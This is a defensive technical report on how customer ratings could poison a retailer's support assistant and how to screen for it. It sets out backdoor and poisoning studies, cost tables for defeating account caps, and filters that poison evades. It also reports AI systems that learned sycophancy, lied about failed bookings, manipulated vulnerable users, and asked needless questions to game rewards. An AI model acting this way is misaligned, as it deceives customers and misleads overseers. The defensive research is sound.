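The multiple-choice results exaggerate what a customer would experience. A model that picks at random between two statements is wrong half the time, so an error rate of 51% means the model no longer favors the true statement but barely favors the false one. Customers also don't usually give the assistant two statements to choose from.

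Poisoned examples about the invented animal and the false news had no clear effect on the model's open-ended answers in training sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but an attacker could rarely supply half of a company's training data.

The attack was weak mainly because the attacker couldn't write training data directly. When Hillel and colleagues put the question and the false answer into 200 training examples, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open answers.

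Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to push a model toward something it can already do than to override what it has learned with an invented fact. If so, the retailer should worry less about its assistant describing a made-up product than about it granting refunds or skipping identity checks. The assistant can already do both, and hostile ratings might make it do so more often.

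The effects under DPO were much smaller. The model chose the false claim about the animal in 11% of multiple-choice tests, compared with the model before training, and repeated it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, but they are far below KTO's 51% and 65%. Still, some effect remained when the training method changed.

The study also simulated the attacker's ratings instead of collecting them through a real service. Hillel and colleagues tried the contrived prompt on GPT-5, which gave the false statement 43% of the time. This suggests a much stronger model would also produce replies an attacker could approve, but they did not train GPT-5 on such ratings. Commercial systems may have safeguards that outside researchers can't test. The team contacted major providers about the problem.

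### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The claim that 100 poisoned ratings can still affect a model when mixed with 10,000 clean ones fits with a larger study of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison because they train on more text.

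In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models to test this assumption. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise.

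The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned documents.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. They mixed the poisoned examples into datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They summarized the results with a formula, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* is the number of poisoned examples:

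success rate ≈ (2 ÷ *n*)^(0.9^*k*)

By this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples for a dataset of 100,000 examples than for one of 1,000. The formula is rough, because it puts the 80% mark lower than the experiments did, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only if the training settings stay the same. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) 16-fold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Poisoned examples worked best when spread throughout the dataset, as a customer's ratings would be if the retailer shuffled its data. When Souly and colleagues put them all at the beginning, later training on clean data eventually removed most of the effect.

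This suggests the retailer's later updates could weaken a backdoor even if nobody noticed it, unless the attacker kept adding examples. But *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that clean training can also strengthen a backdoor if it uses reinforcement learning, so the retailer can't assume the backdoor will fade.

### Does the result apply to ratings?

Souly and colleagues tested attackers who write the training text, not customers who rate replies. A written example shows the model exactly what to do, while a rating only makes one of the model's own replies somewhat more or less likely. Consistent with this, Hillel and colleagues found that 200 written examples were enough to change most open answers about the invented animal, while 2,000 poisoned ratings in a dataset of 5,000 had no clear effect on them.

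A secret trigger phrase also helps a backdoor survive further training. The phrase almost never appears in clean data, so adding more clean data does little to remove the backdoor. A customer who wants to change how the assistant treats everyone can't rely on a secret phrase, so honest ratings on the same subject work against the attack. The clean data in Hillel and colleagues' experiments was general and mostly unrelated to the planted claims, so it barely counteracted them.

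At the retailer, resistance to poisoning would probably depend on the subject of the conversation. Thousands of honest customers rate conversations about late parcels each month, so their ratings would far outnumber 100 hostile ones. A rarely sold kettle might come up in only five rated conversations, so hostile ratings could easily outnumber honest ones. The danger is therefore better judged by the number of poisoned ratings for rare subjects and by their share for common ones. No experiment has yet tested this distinction on real support data.

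*Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) gives some further support for the idea that poisoning takes a fixed number of examples. It covers reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers, as it might for math problems. The attack changed only the prompts and needed about 200 poisoned examples regardless of dataset size. However, it planted a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues' attack did.

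Even if a small number of examples is enough, the attacker still has to get them into the training data. Anthropic, which took part in Souly and colleagues' study, argues that this access is the main obstacle. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard it would be for someone posting comments on public websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they scanned. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments remained after software extracted the text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13% that a comment aimed at a random page reaches the training data, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents.

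The retailer has made poisoning an update much easier by training on every rated conversation. A customer who wants 250 conversations in the next update needs to have only 250 if they rate each one, but more than 8,000 if they rate none. Sampling rated conversations instead of using all of them would reduce this advantage.

### Poisoning pairs of replies

Before researchers studied attacks by ordinary users, most work on poisoning preference tuning assumed an attacker with more access. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, built a benchmark for these attacks and ran it on 22 models with up to 32 billion weights. In one attack, the attacker adds a trigger to the prompt and edits the preferred reply to mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Starbucks. In the other, the attacker swaps the preferred and rejected replies, which teaches the model to be less helpful or truthful when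 the trigger appears.

For the first attack, Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the pairs. They measured how much more often the poisoned model mentioned the name after the trigger than a clean model did. Averaged over four names, the increase ranged from under one percentage point for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Without the trigger, most of the models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

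Larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable than smaller ones. The increase was 67 points for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 but only 12 for the 13-billion version. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it was 8 points at 0.5 billion weights, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. The retailer therefore can't judge how vulnerable its model is from the model's size or from tests on a related model.

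Fu and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning grows steadily with the logarithm of the poisoned share. This is compatible with the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. In a dataset of fixed size, doubling the share also doubles the number, so the trend could be due to either.

A customer could not edit the preferred reply or swap the pairs, so these results apply more to the contractors who label the retailer's data. *DPOison-VL* (2026), a newer study of models that handle images as well as text, improves the attacker's choice of examples. It scores each possible poisoned example by how far one training step on it would move the model toward the wrong reply, so the attacker can use the most damaging ones.

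### Poisoning through prompts alone

Some attacks don't need ratings from the attacker. A company may collect customers' prompts, have its model answer them, and use a reward model to score the answers. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for prompts that lead to toxic answers that the reward model scores highly. Training then reinforces those answers without anyone approving them.

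When 1% of the prompts were malicious, the model's toxicity score as much as doubled in answers to prompts that contained a trigger word. Chen and colleagues conclude that any company that trains on users' prompts may be unable to avoid such attacks. This conclusion goes further than the result supports, because a doubled score can still be low, and a company can filter the prompts or check the answers before training.

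For the retailer, 1% of the training set is 500 conversations. An attacker who didn't rate any of their own conversations would need about 16,000 of them for 500 to be selected by chance, and that much traffic from one source would be easy to notice. The attack also depends on a reward model, so it would not work the same way against a company that trains directly on thumbs ratings.

### Evidence from commercial systems

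None of these studies reports a case in which customers used ratings to plant a chosen behavior in a commercial language model. Souly and colleagues poisoned their own copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but other customers could not use that copy. They also say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, in which they would plant the data and the resulting backdoor would survive realistic later training.

Besides Tay, MITRE's catalogue includes a case from computer security, also copied on PromptRiskDB. Researchers noticed a sudden rise in samples of one ransomware family on a popular service where people share suspected viruses. Someone had used a tool to make many variants of one file and submitted them within a short time. Some variants could not run, but they still counted as the same ransomware. The case shows that outsiders have flooded a shared service with altered data, although that service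 collects files, not conversations.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Companies rarely publish their feedback data, and hostile ratings look much like ordinary ones. If a model started granting too many refunds after an update, the company might blame a change in the data or a training error.

Such attacks could be rare because the attacker doesn't know how the company selects and filters its data, has to wait for the next update, and may never find out whether the attack worked. Someone who only wants a refund for themselves would do better with a prompt injection, so the more likely attackers are rival sellers or groups that plan to claim refunds from many accounts over several months.

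## Screening feedback and limiting each user's influence

The retailer can defend against hostile ratings by checking each rating before using it and by training in ways that limit the harm from any hostile ones that pass the checks.

### Account checks, rate limits and caps

The simplest check is whether a rating comes from a signed-in account with a confirmed email address or phone number. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) examined such checks for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. In simulations, roughly a thousand hostile votes could change a model's rank. Without defenses, the attack would cost about $440. The study's formula for the attacker's cost, simplified for a retailer with one assistant, is:

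cost = (accounts needed × price per account) + (ratings submitted × cost per rating)

Requiring people to sign in makes each account more expensive for an attacker. A rate limit, which restricts how many ratings an account can submit in a day, means the attacker needs more accounts. The study suggests basing the limit on ordinary use, for example the median number of actions per user. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, raises the cost of each rating, although some services sell automated solutions.

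Unlike a rate limit, a cap lets the customer chat and rate as often as she likes, but the retailer trains on at most two of her conversations a month. Because she never notices the cap, the retailer can set it much lower than a rate limit.

### Similar prompts and dictated answers

Next, the retailer can look for accounts that send similar messages by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. Exact matching would miss some of these accounts because attackers can vary the wording. Hillel and colleagues varied their contrived prompt by having the model flip a coin, pick a random bit or play a game, and mixing these versions worked at least as well as repeating one. The retailer should compare the assistant's replies as well as the prompts, since an attacker can reword a prompt freely but needs the assistant to keep making the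 same claim.

The Chatbot Arena study also tested a way to find suspicious voters. The method calculates how likely an ordinary user would be to cast the same votes as the user being checked, and flags that user if fewer than 1% of simulated ordinary users have such an unlikely record. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target model wasn't involved, but not those who voted according to the site's public ranking.

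A cap of two ratings makes this test much weaker, because so few reveal little about a person. If ordinary customers approve 80% of replies, 64% of them would approve two in a row. The retailer would do better to test groups of accounts that share a device, a payment card or a delivery address.

Chatbot Arena can also ignore repeated prompts, so an attacker would need new ones, which the study estimates would cost about $2.20 each. That figure doesn't apply to the retailer because it includes training software to recognize which model wrote each reply, and an attacker there already knows that.

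The retailer should also reject ratings when the customer dictated the answer. Hillel and colleagues' prompts contained the false statement, so a program could detect similar prompts by measuring how much of each reply appears in the customer's message. Customers have few honest reasons to dictate a support answer, except to confirm details such as an order number. An attacker could avoid this filter by only hinting at the claim, but would then have less control over the reply.

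### A second judgment

A trusted person or a judge model can then decide whether the rating makes sense. Reviewing all 20,000 ratings by hand would take about 670 hours a month at two minutes each. The retailer could instead run every rating through a judge model and have staff review the ones it flags as wrong, plus a random sample of the rest.

Screening feedback should catch a thumbs-up on an obviously bad answer. It is much less useful against what Fendley and colleagues call clean-label poisoning, in which a human reviewer would consider every poisoned example correctly labeled. If a rival seller approves only accurate replies that happen to recommend its brand, each rating looks reasonable, and the problem is visible only in the pattern across ratings.

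Another option is to replace ratings with rewards that a program can check. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this kind of reinforcement learning uses no outside preference labels for attackers to poison, although they can still poison the prompts.

### What 200 hostile ratings would cost

Finally, the retailer can train on a random sample of the ratings that pass these checks. If an attacker needs 200 ratings to reach the training data and each account is capped at two, the attack takes 100 accounts. If the retailer also samples only a quarter of the ratings, the attacker needs to submit about 800 ratings from 400 accounts.

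The main obstacle to opening many accounts is often a code sent by text message, but sellers with large stocks of SIM cards will receive these codes for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, puts the average price of a verification at $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan. Verifying an Amazon account costs $0.12 on average worldwide. The underlying study, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), tracked prices in 197 countries.

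| Retailer's rule | Ratings to submit | Accounts | Cost at US price | Cost at Japanese price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, all ratings used | 200 | 1 | $0.26 | $4.93 |
| Cap of two | 200 | 100 | $26 | $493 |
| Cap of two, a quarter sampled | 800 | 400 | $104 | $1,972 |

The real cost would be somewhat higher because some verification codes fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. At the 21% rate, an attacker who also has to pay for the failed codes would spend about $495 on 400 US accounts. The attacker would also need to hold 800 conversations, which would take 40 hours at three minutes each, though software could automate most of this.

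These sums are still small for a company that wants to damage a rival. The retailer could make accounts more expensive by using ratings only from customers who have bought something and can no longer return it. If the cheapest order costs $10, 400 accounts would then cost $4,000.

The calculation also assumes that the retailer applies the cap before sampling. If it samples first and then takes at most two conversations per account, an attacker can submit 20 ratings from each of 100 accounts and get almost 200 into the training data. Under the stricter rule, 100 accounts would contribute about 50 ratings to each monthly update, but an attacker could reuse them to contribute 200 over four months, although later training might weaken the effect of the earlier ones. An attacker could also pay real customers or use stolen accounts, which would pass most account checks.

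Sampling reduces the number of hostile ratings but not their share, because it removes honest ratings at the same rate. It therefore helps only if the number matters more than the share, as Hillel and colleagues' results suggest. The figure of 200 is only a guess.

### Models that vote

Some hostile ratings will get past screening. One way to limit their effect is to split the training data into separate slices, train a model on each, and have the models vote on every token of the answer. Each training example belongs to one slice, so it can influence only one model's vote on each token.

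This makes it possible to prove a limit on what an attacker can do. Suppose 14 of 20 models vote for one token and four vote for the runner-up, a lead of ten. In the worst case, changing one example switches one model's vote from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Four changed examples therefore can't alter the result. In general, an answer is safe against *k* changed examples if:

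votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2*k* + 1

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended this method from classification to text generation. They tested it on Fu and colleagues' name-mentioning attack, with 10% of the preference data poisoned. For the small model OLMo-1B and the name Tesla, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against 20 voting models. Voting reduced the attack's success rate for every model and name they tested.

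They also split 50,000 examples of tool calls, as many as in the retailer's training set, into 500 slices. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool. The voting models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The published comparison doesn't include a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much splitting the data reduced accuracy.

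On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds with 500 models, compared with 0.3 seconds with one. If each of the retailer's conversations needs five answers, the 500 models would keep about 290 processors busy all month, while a single model would need less than one. Adding processors can shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. Training only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54%.

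The guarantees are also much weaker for preference tuning. With 20 slices and simple voting, only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model, had a first token that nine changed examples provably could not alter. A more elaborate voting method raised this share to between 42% and 62%.

The retailer should put all of a customer's conversations in the same slice, so that the guarantee covers accounts instead of single ratings. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) shows that the proof also works for related pieces of data, as long as changing one affects only one slice. With 500 slices, an attacker whose accounts are assigned at random would need about 350 accounts to reach half the slices. Those accounts would cost $91 at the US price, so even a mathematical guarantee provides little protection if accounts are cheap. In practice the attacker would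 need many more accounts, because the proof assumes that one bad example completely controls a model, which is rarely true.

A version that takes less computation is to train a few adapters on different groups of customers and compare their answers before training the real update. Random groups would each contain a similar share of the fake accounts, so all the adapters might shift in the same way. Grouping customers by account age reveals more. If only the adapter trained on new accounts produces answers that describe a kettle as unsafe, the retailer knows to check the feedback from those accounts.

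### Preference tuning that resists flipped labels

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a way to limit the damage an attacker can do by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a training pair. A swap does more damage when the two replies are very different. The method calculates the possible damage for each pair and removes the pairs with the highest scores, without trying to work out which ones an attacker has altered.

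One experiment flipped 30% of 160,000 training pairs and measured the resulting model's distance from one trained on clean data, where zero means no difference. When the attacker flipped the most damaging pairs, the distance was 0.155 with ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) and 0.018 with the new method. That attack favors the new method, which removes exactly those pairs. Against an attack designed to push the model toward chosen answers, the new method reduced the distance by only 9% compared with a similar method that kept all the pairs.

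The method also removes honest data, and Yang and colleagues found that for smaller attacks this could do more harm than the attack itself. The retailer would probably face far less than 30% poisoned data. It also collects ratings of single replies, not pairs. The main experiments used simple models, not full language models. The idea is worth researching further, but these results don't yet justify the retailer adopting it.

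### Tracing a behavior to its examples

If a trained candidate behaves strangely, the retailer will want to find the conversations that caused it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two approaches. One is to search the training data for text that matches the model's output. The other is to compare gradients to estimate which examples pushed the weights toward the behavior, which can find examples that share no wording with the output.

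Gradient-based tracing methods are not yet reliable enough to decide whose ratings to delete. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for answering one made-up word with another, so the cause of the behavior was known. Standard tracing methods found the responsible answers at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but a method that measured only the size of each training step, and used no information about the behavior, did about as well. The tracing methods had mostly found which steps changed the model, not which answers taught it the behavior. Finer-grained results varied between training runs, and even between two sets of answers from the same model.

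Nautiyal did find a more consistent signal in the gradients of the tokens that made up the planted word. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that the examples a method identifies as responsible for a behavior also depend on how researchers define that behavior and which formula they use.

Retraining gives much stronger evidence. In an earlier version of Nautiyal's experiment, leaving out the specially rewarded answers reduced the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of random answers had no effect. The retailer can use tracing to list suspect conversations, then train one adapter without them and another without an equal number of random conversations. It can also test its tracing tool by planting harmless bad examples and checking whether they rank highly, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) does to evaluate such methods.

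### Poison that filters miss

Automatic filters for unusual training examples have performed badly on preference data. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) added a trigger to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected replies. They could plant a backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of the data, or about 212 pairs, when they chose the most influential pairs, compared with 4–5% when they chose pairs at random. They also tested four filters on a dataset that was 5% poisoned.

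| What the filter looks for | Result |
|---|---|
| Examples whose internal representations stand out | The poison did not stand out |
| Clusters of examples with unusual gradients | Mostly poisoned clusters contained only one to five examples |
| Examples with the highest loss | Missed most of the poison |
| Examples with the lowest loss | Caught 60% of the poison chosen by influence score, but did poorly on the other two kinds |

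Three of these ideas came from research on image classifiers, where poisoned data tends to be easier to spot. *SAFER* (2025) cites similar evidence from reward models, where flipping 0.3% of labels was enough to evade conventional defenses.

An ordinary customer would find this attack hard to copy. Pathmanathan and colleagues chose the influential pairs by first training a model on the clean dataset, which a customer can't see. Without a trigger, even well-chosen poisoned pairs had to make up about 25% of the data. The attack is more worrying when it comes from contractors or staff who can read the dataset and change its labels.

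*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that adds new preference pairs to a reward model's training data. The preferred replies praised or criticized a target such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, but otherwise closely resembled ordinary good replies. Poisoning 1–5% of the data succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. In one dataset, models poisoned to praise the target did so in at least 95% of test answers. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary preferences stayed at about 72%, so a company that checked only this score would have missed the attack.

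Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that detecting such poison is ineffective, and recommend training the reward model on data from a trusted or separate source. When they used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned model's replies, it rarely picked ones that mentioned the target, unless most of the replies did. They did not retrain the language model on those selections, so the benefit during training is untested. This is a good reason for the retailer to have its own staff rate the data for any reward model or judge, and to keep customers' ratings out of that data.

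### What screening costs honest customers

When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter will discard more honest ratings than hostile ones. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 ratings are hostile, and a filter flags 80% of those and 3% of the honest ones. It flags 160 hostile ratings and 594 honest ones, so nearly four out of five flagged ratings are honest.

Screening is more likely to wrongly flag customers who write in an uncommon language or describe an unusual problem. A real product fault can also look like a coordinated attack, because many customers with the same broken kettle will send similar complaints in the same week. Deleting this feedback would leave the assistant with less training data about the fault just when customers need help with it.

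Requiring an account excludes people who ask questions before they buy, and some customers may rate differently when they are no longer anonymous. Caps and sampling also weaken the signal from rare problems. If an office manager reports the same fault in 12 machines, a cap of two discards ten of the reports. If a problem comes up in eight rated conversations, sampling a quarter keeps two on average, with a 10% chance of keeping none.

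A few hostile ratings have the most influence on rare subjects, so it makes more sense for the retailer to have a person review every rating on those subjects than to keep them all automatically. There are few enough for this to be practical. For common subjects such as late parcels, the retailer can use strict caps and sampling without losing much useful feedback.

### Signs that should stop an update

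Before training begins, the retailer should compare each month's ratings with those of previous months. Some patterns justify holding the update until someone explains them.

| Sign in the logs | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on one product rise from five a month to 40 | A faulty batch or a sale | Whether these customers bought the product |
| Many accounts approve the same unusual claim | The claim is true and newly important | The claim itself, against the retailer's documents |
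| New accounts supply a much larger share of ratings | A holiday rush | Shared devices, cards and addresses |
| More approved replies repeat text from the customer's prompt | A change in how the assistant confirms details | A sample of the prompts |
| Customers approve replies on one subject that trusted raters reject | Customers dislike a policy or misunderstand it | Whether the disagreement comes from a few linked accounts |

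If the suspicious ratings concern refunds, identity checks or product safety, the retailer should hold the whole update, because a mistake in these areas could be serious. If they concern something minor, the retailer can leave those ratings out and continue with the update. Customers keep using the previous version in the meantime, so a week's delay usually does the retailer little harm.

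## How honest feedback can make a model worse

Even if the retailer removed every hostile rating, the honest ones could still make its assistant worse. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that her refund will arrive in three days, and she presses thumbs-up. If the refund request failed, she will find out only after rating the chat. Another customer tries to return a kettle after the deadline, gets a correct refusal and presses thumbs-down. Both ratings are honest, but training on them makes false promises more likely and correct refusals less likely.

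### What a rating leaves out

A rating records how satisfied a customer feels with an answer at one moment. The customer often can't check whether the answer is true, and its consequences may come days later or affect somebody else.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with 200 people and a shopping chatbot. Participants needed a product with a certain feature, but only the chatbot could see which products had it. They decided whether to buy a product, and rated the chat. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs and chose to keep or return it. Finally, everyone rated the chat again.

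The study compared two versions of a Llama 3 model. One was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the rater saw a simulated outcome. A language model gave the ratings used in training.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
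| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at ratings from the end of the chat would have thought the two versions equally good.

A model can also learn habits that merely tend to accompany good ratings. Users of Meta's chatbot often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In the version they trained with the most weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. That version also asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. It received 28% more hearts, but its measured helpfulness fell by 16%. A version trained with a third as much weight on hearts had a smaller gain in hearts (9.7%) and a smaller drop in helpfulness (4%).

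### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

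OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In its early assessment, the company said the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

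The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

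The live trial was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up by flattery would do well.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

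In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Its fuller account, on May 2, promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- treat problems of behavior, such as unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even when live trials look good
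- give more weight to hands-on testing
- in some cases, let volunteers try an update before its release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Neither account reports a test that removed only the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so we don't know how much that reward contributed. OpenAI says user feedback "likely" amplified the change.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

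Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the problem could get much worse. They repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
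| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful wish | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket | Hiding that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | Persuading the user to try it, since the simulated experience was pleasant | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

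The booking setting is the closest to customer support. The retailer's customers can't see whether a refund request went through either, so they may rate a false "your refund is on its way" higher than an honest error message.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tried making only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, but treated nearly everyone else normally. A company that reviewed a random sample of its conversations could easily miss this.

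Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the mix. It improved scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking.

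All the users in this study were simulated, and some behaved unrealistically. Later evidence from real users supports part of the result. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched over 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude for chats that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgments and decisions. Users gave these chats a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, and those users often expressed regret.

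The study can't show how the same users would have rated a better answer. It also found that a carefully built reward need not reflect users' preferences. The researchers generated several replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and chose among them with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This barely changed the rate of such harmful replies.

Researchers still disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how flawed human ratings can increase it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of open models through each stage of training and found that sycophancy arose mainly before preference training, during pretraining and imitation training. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure sycophancy. Many count how often a model changes its answer when a user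 objects, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that this count also depends on how firmly the model held its original answer. Live customer ratings could still contribute to sycophancy, since the open models were not trained on ratings from their own customers, but removing those ratings might leave much of the sycophancy in place.

### Live training at Cursor

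Cursor trains on users' reactions much faster than the retailer does. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a five-hour cycle for Composer, the company's coding model, in which they collect billions of tokens of user interactions, turn users' responses into rewards, update the weights and run tests. For the edit-suggestion tool Tab, they needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next training step.

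The speed keeps the data on-policy, meaning it comes from the same version of the model the company is training. Older data would show the effects of choices the current model might no longer make. In live trials of Composer 1.5, this kind of training increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing the work, for example by making the invalid tool calls described earlier or by asking unnecessary questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it was not penalized for asking a question instead of making a risky edit.

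Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good then averages −0.2, so asking a question scores better even when the request is clear. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but the engineers wanted Tab to make no suggestion when its confidence was low. With Composer, the share of replies that edited code began to fall steeply. The engineers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

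Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because people who need working code will complain. That is plausible for programmers, who usually respond within an hour and can see whether the code works. The argument is weaker for the retailer, whose customers can't see a failed refund request. The retailer should watch for similar avoidance, such as the assistant asking for an order number it already has or passing every difficult case to staff.

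### Losing refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests even if its training data is harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary public datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

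Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.7% of harmful requests originally, between 34% and 59% after LoRA adapter training on 1,600 examples of general instructions or coding tasks, and between 54% and 84% after full fine-tuning on the same kinds of data. In the adapter runs that weakened refusals, the typical rise was 22 percentage points, of which 9 came within the first 200 examples, so keeping a training run short is not a reliable protection.

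The effect mostly did not appear when the data consisted of math problems or medical exam questions. Llama then answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests. But the same math problems weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that they also caused substantial safety losses in Llama-3.1-8B. Chance also affects the results, which typically differed by 5 points, and once by 26, when Cao and colleagues repeated a training run with a different random seed.

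The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, it still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The information about harmfulness had less influence on the position where the answer starts, or at least was harder to read there. The study does not show that this change caused the weaker refusals.

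The retailer's transcripts fall between general instructions and a narrow task, so we can't predict their effect from these results. Customers' ratings could add to the problem. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting hearts sometimes penalized valid refusals, and removing such examples from its training data barely helped.

### Forgetting older skills

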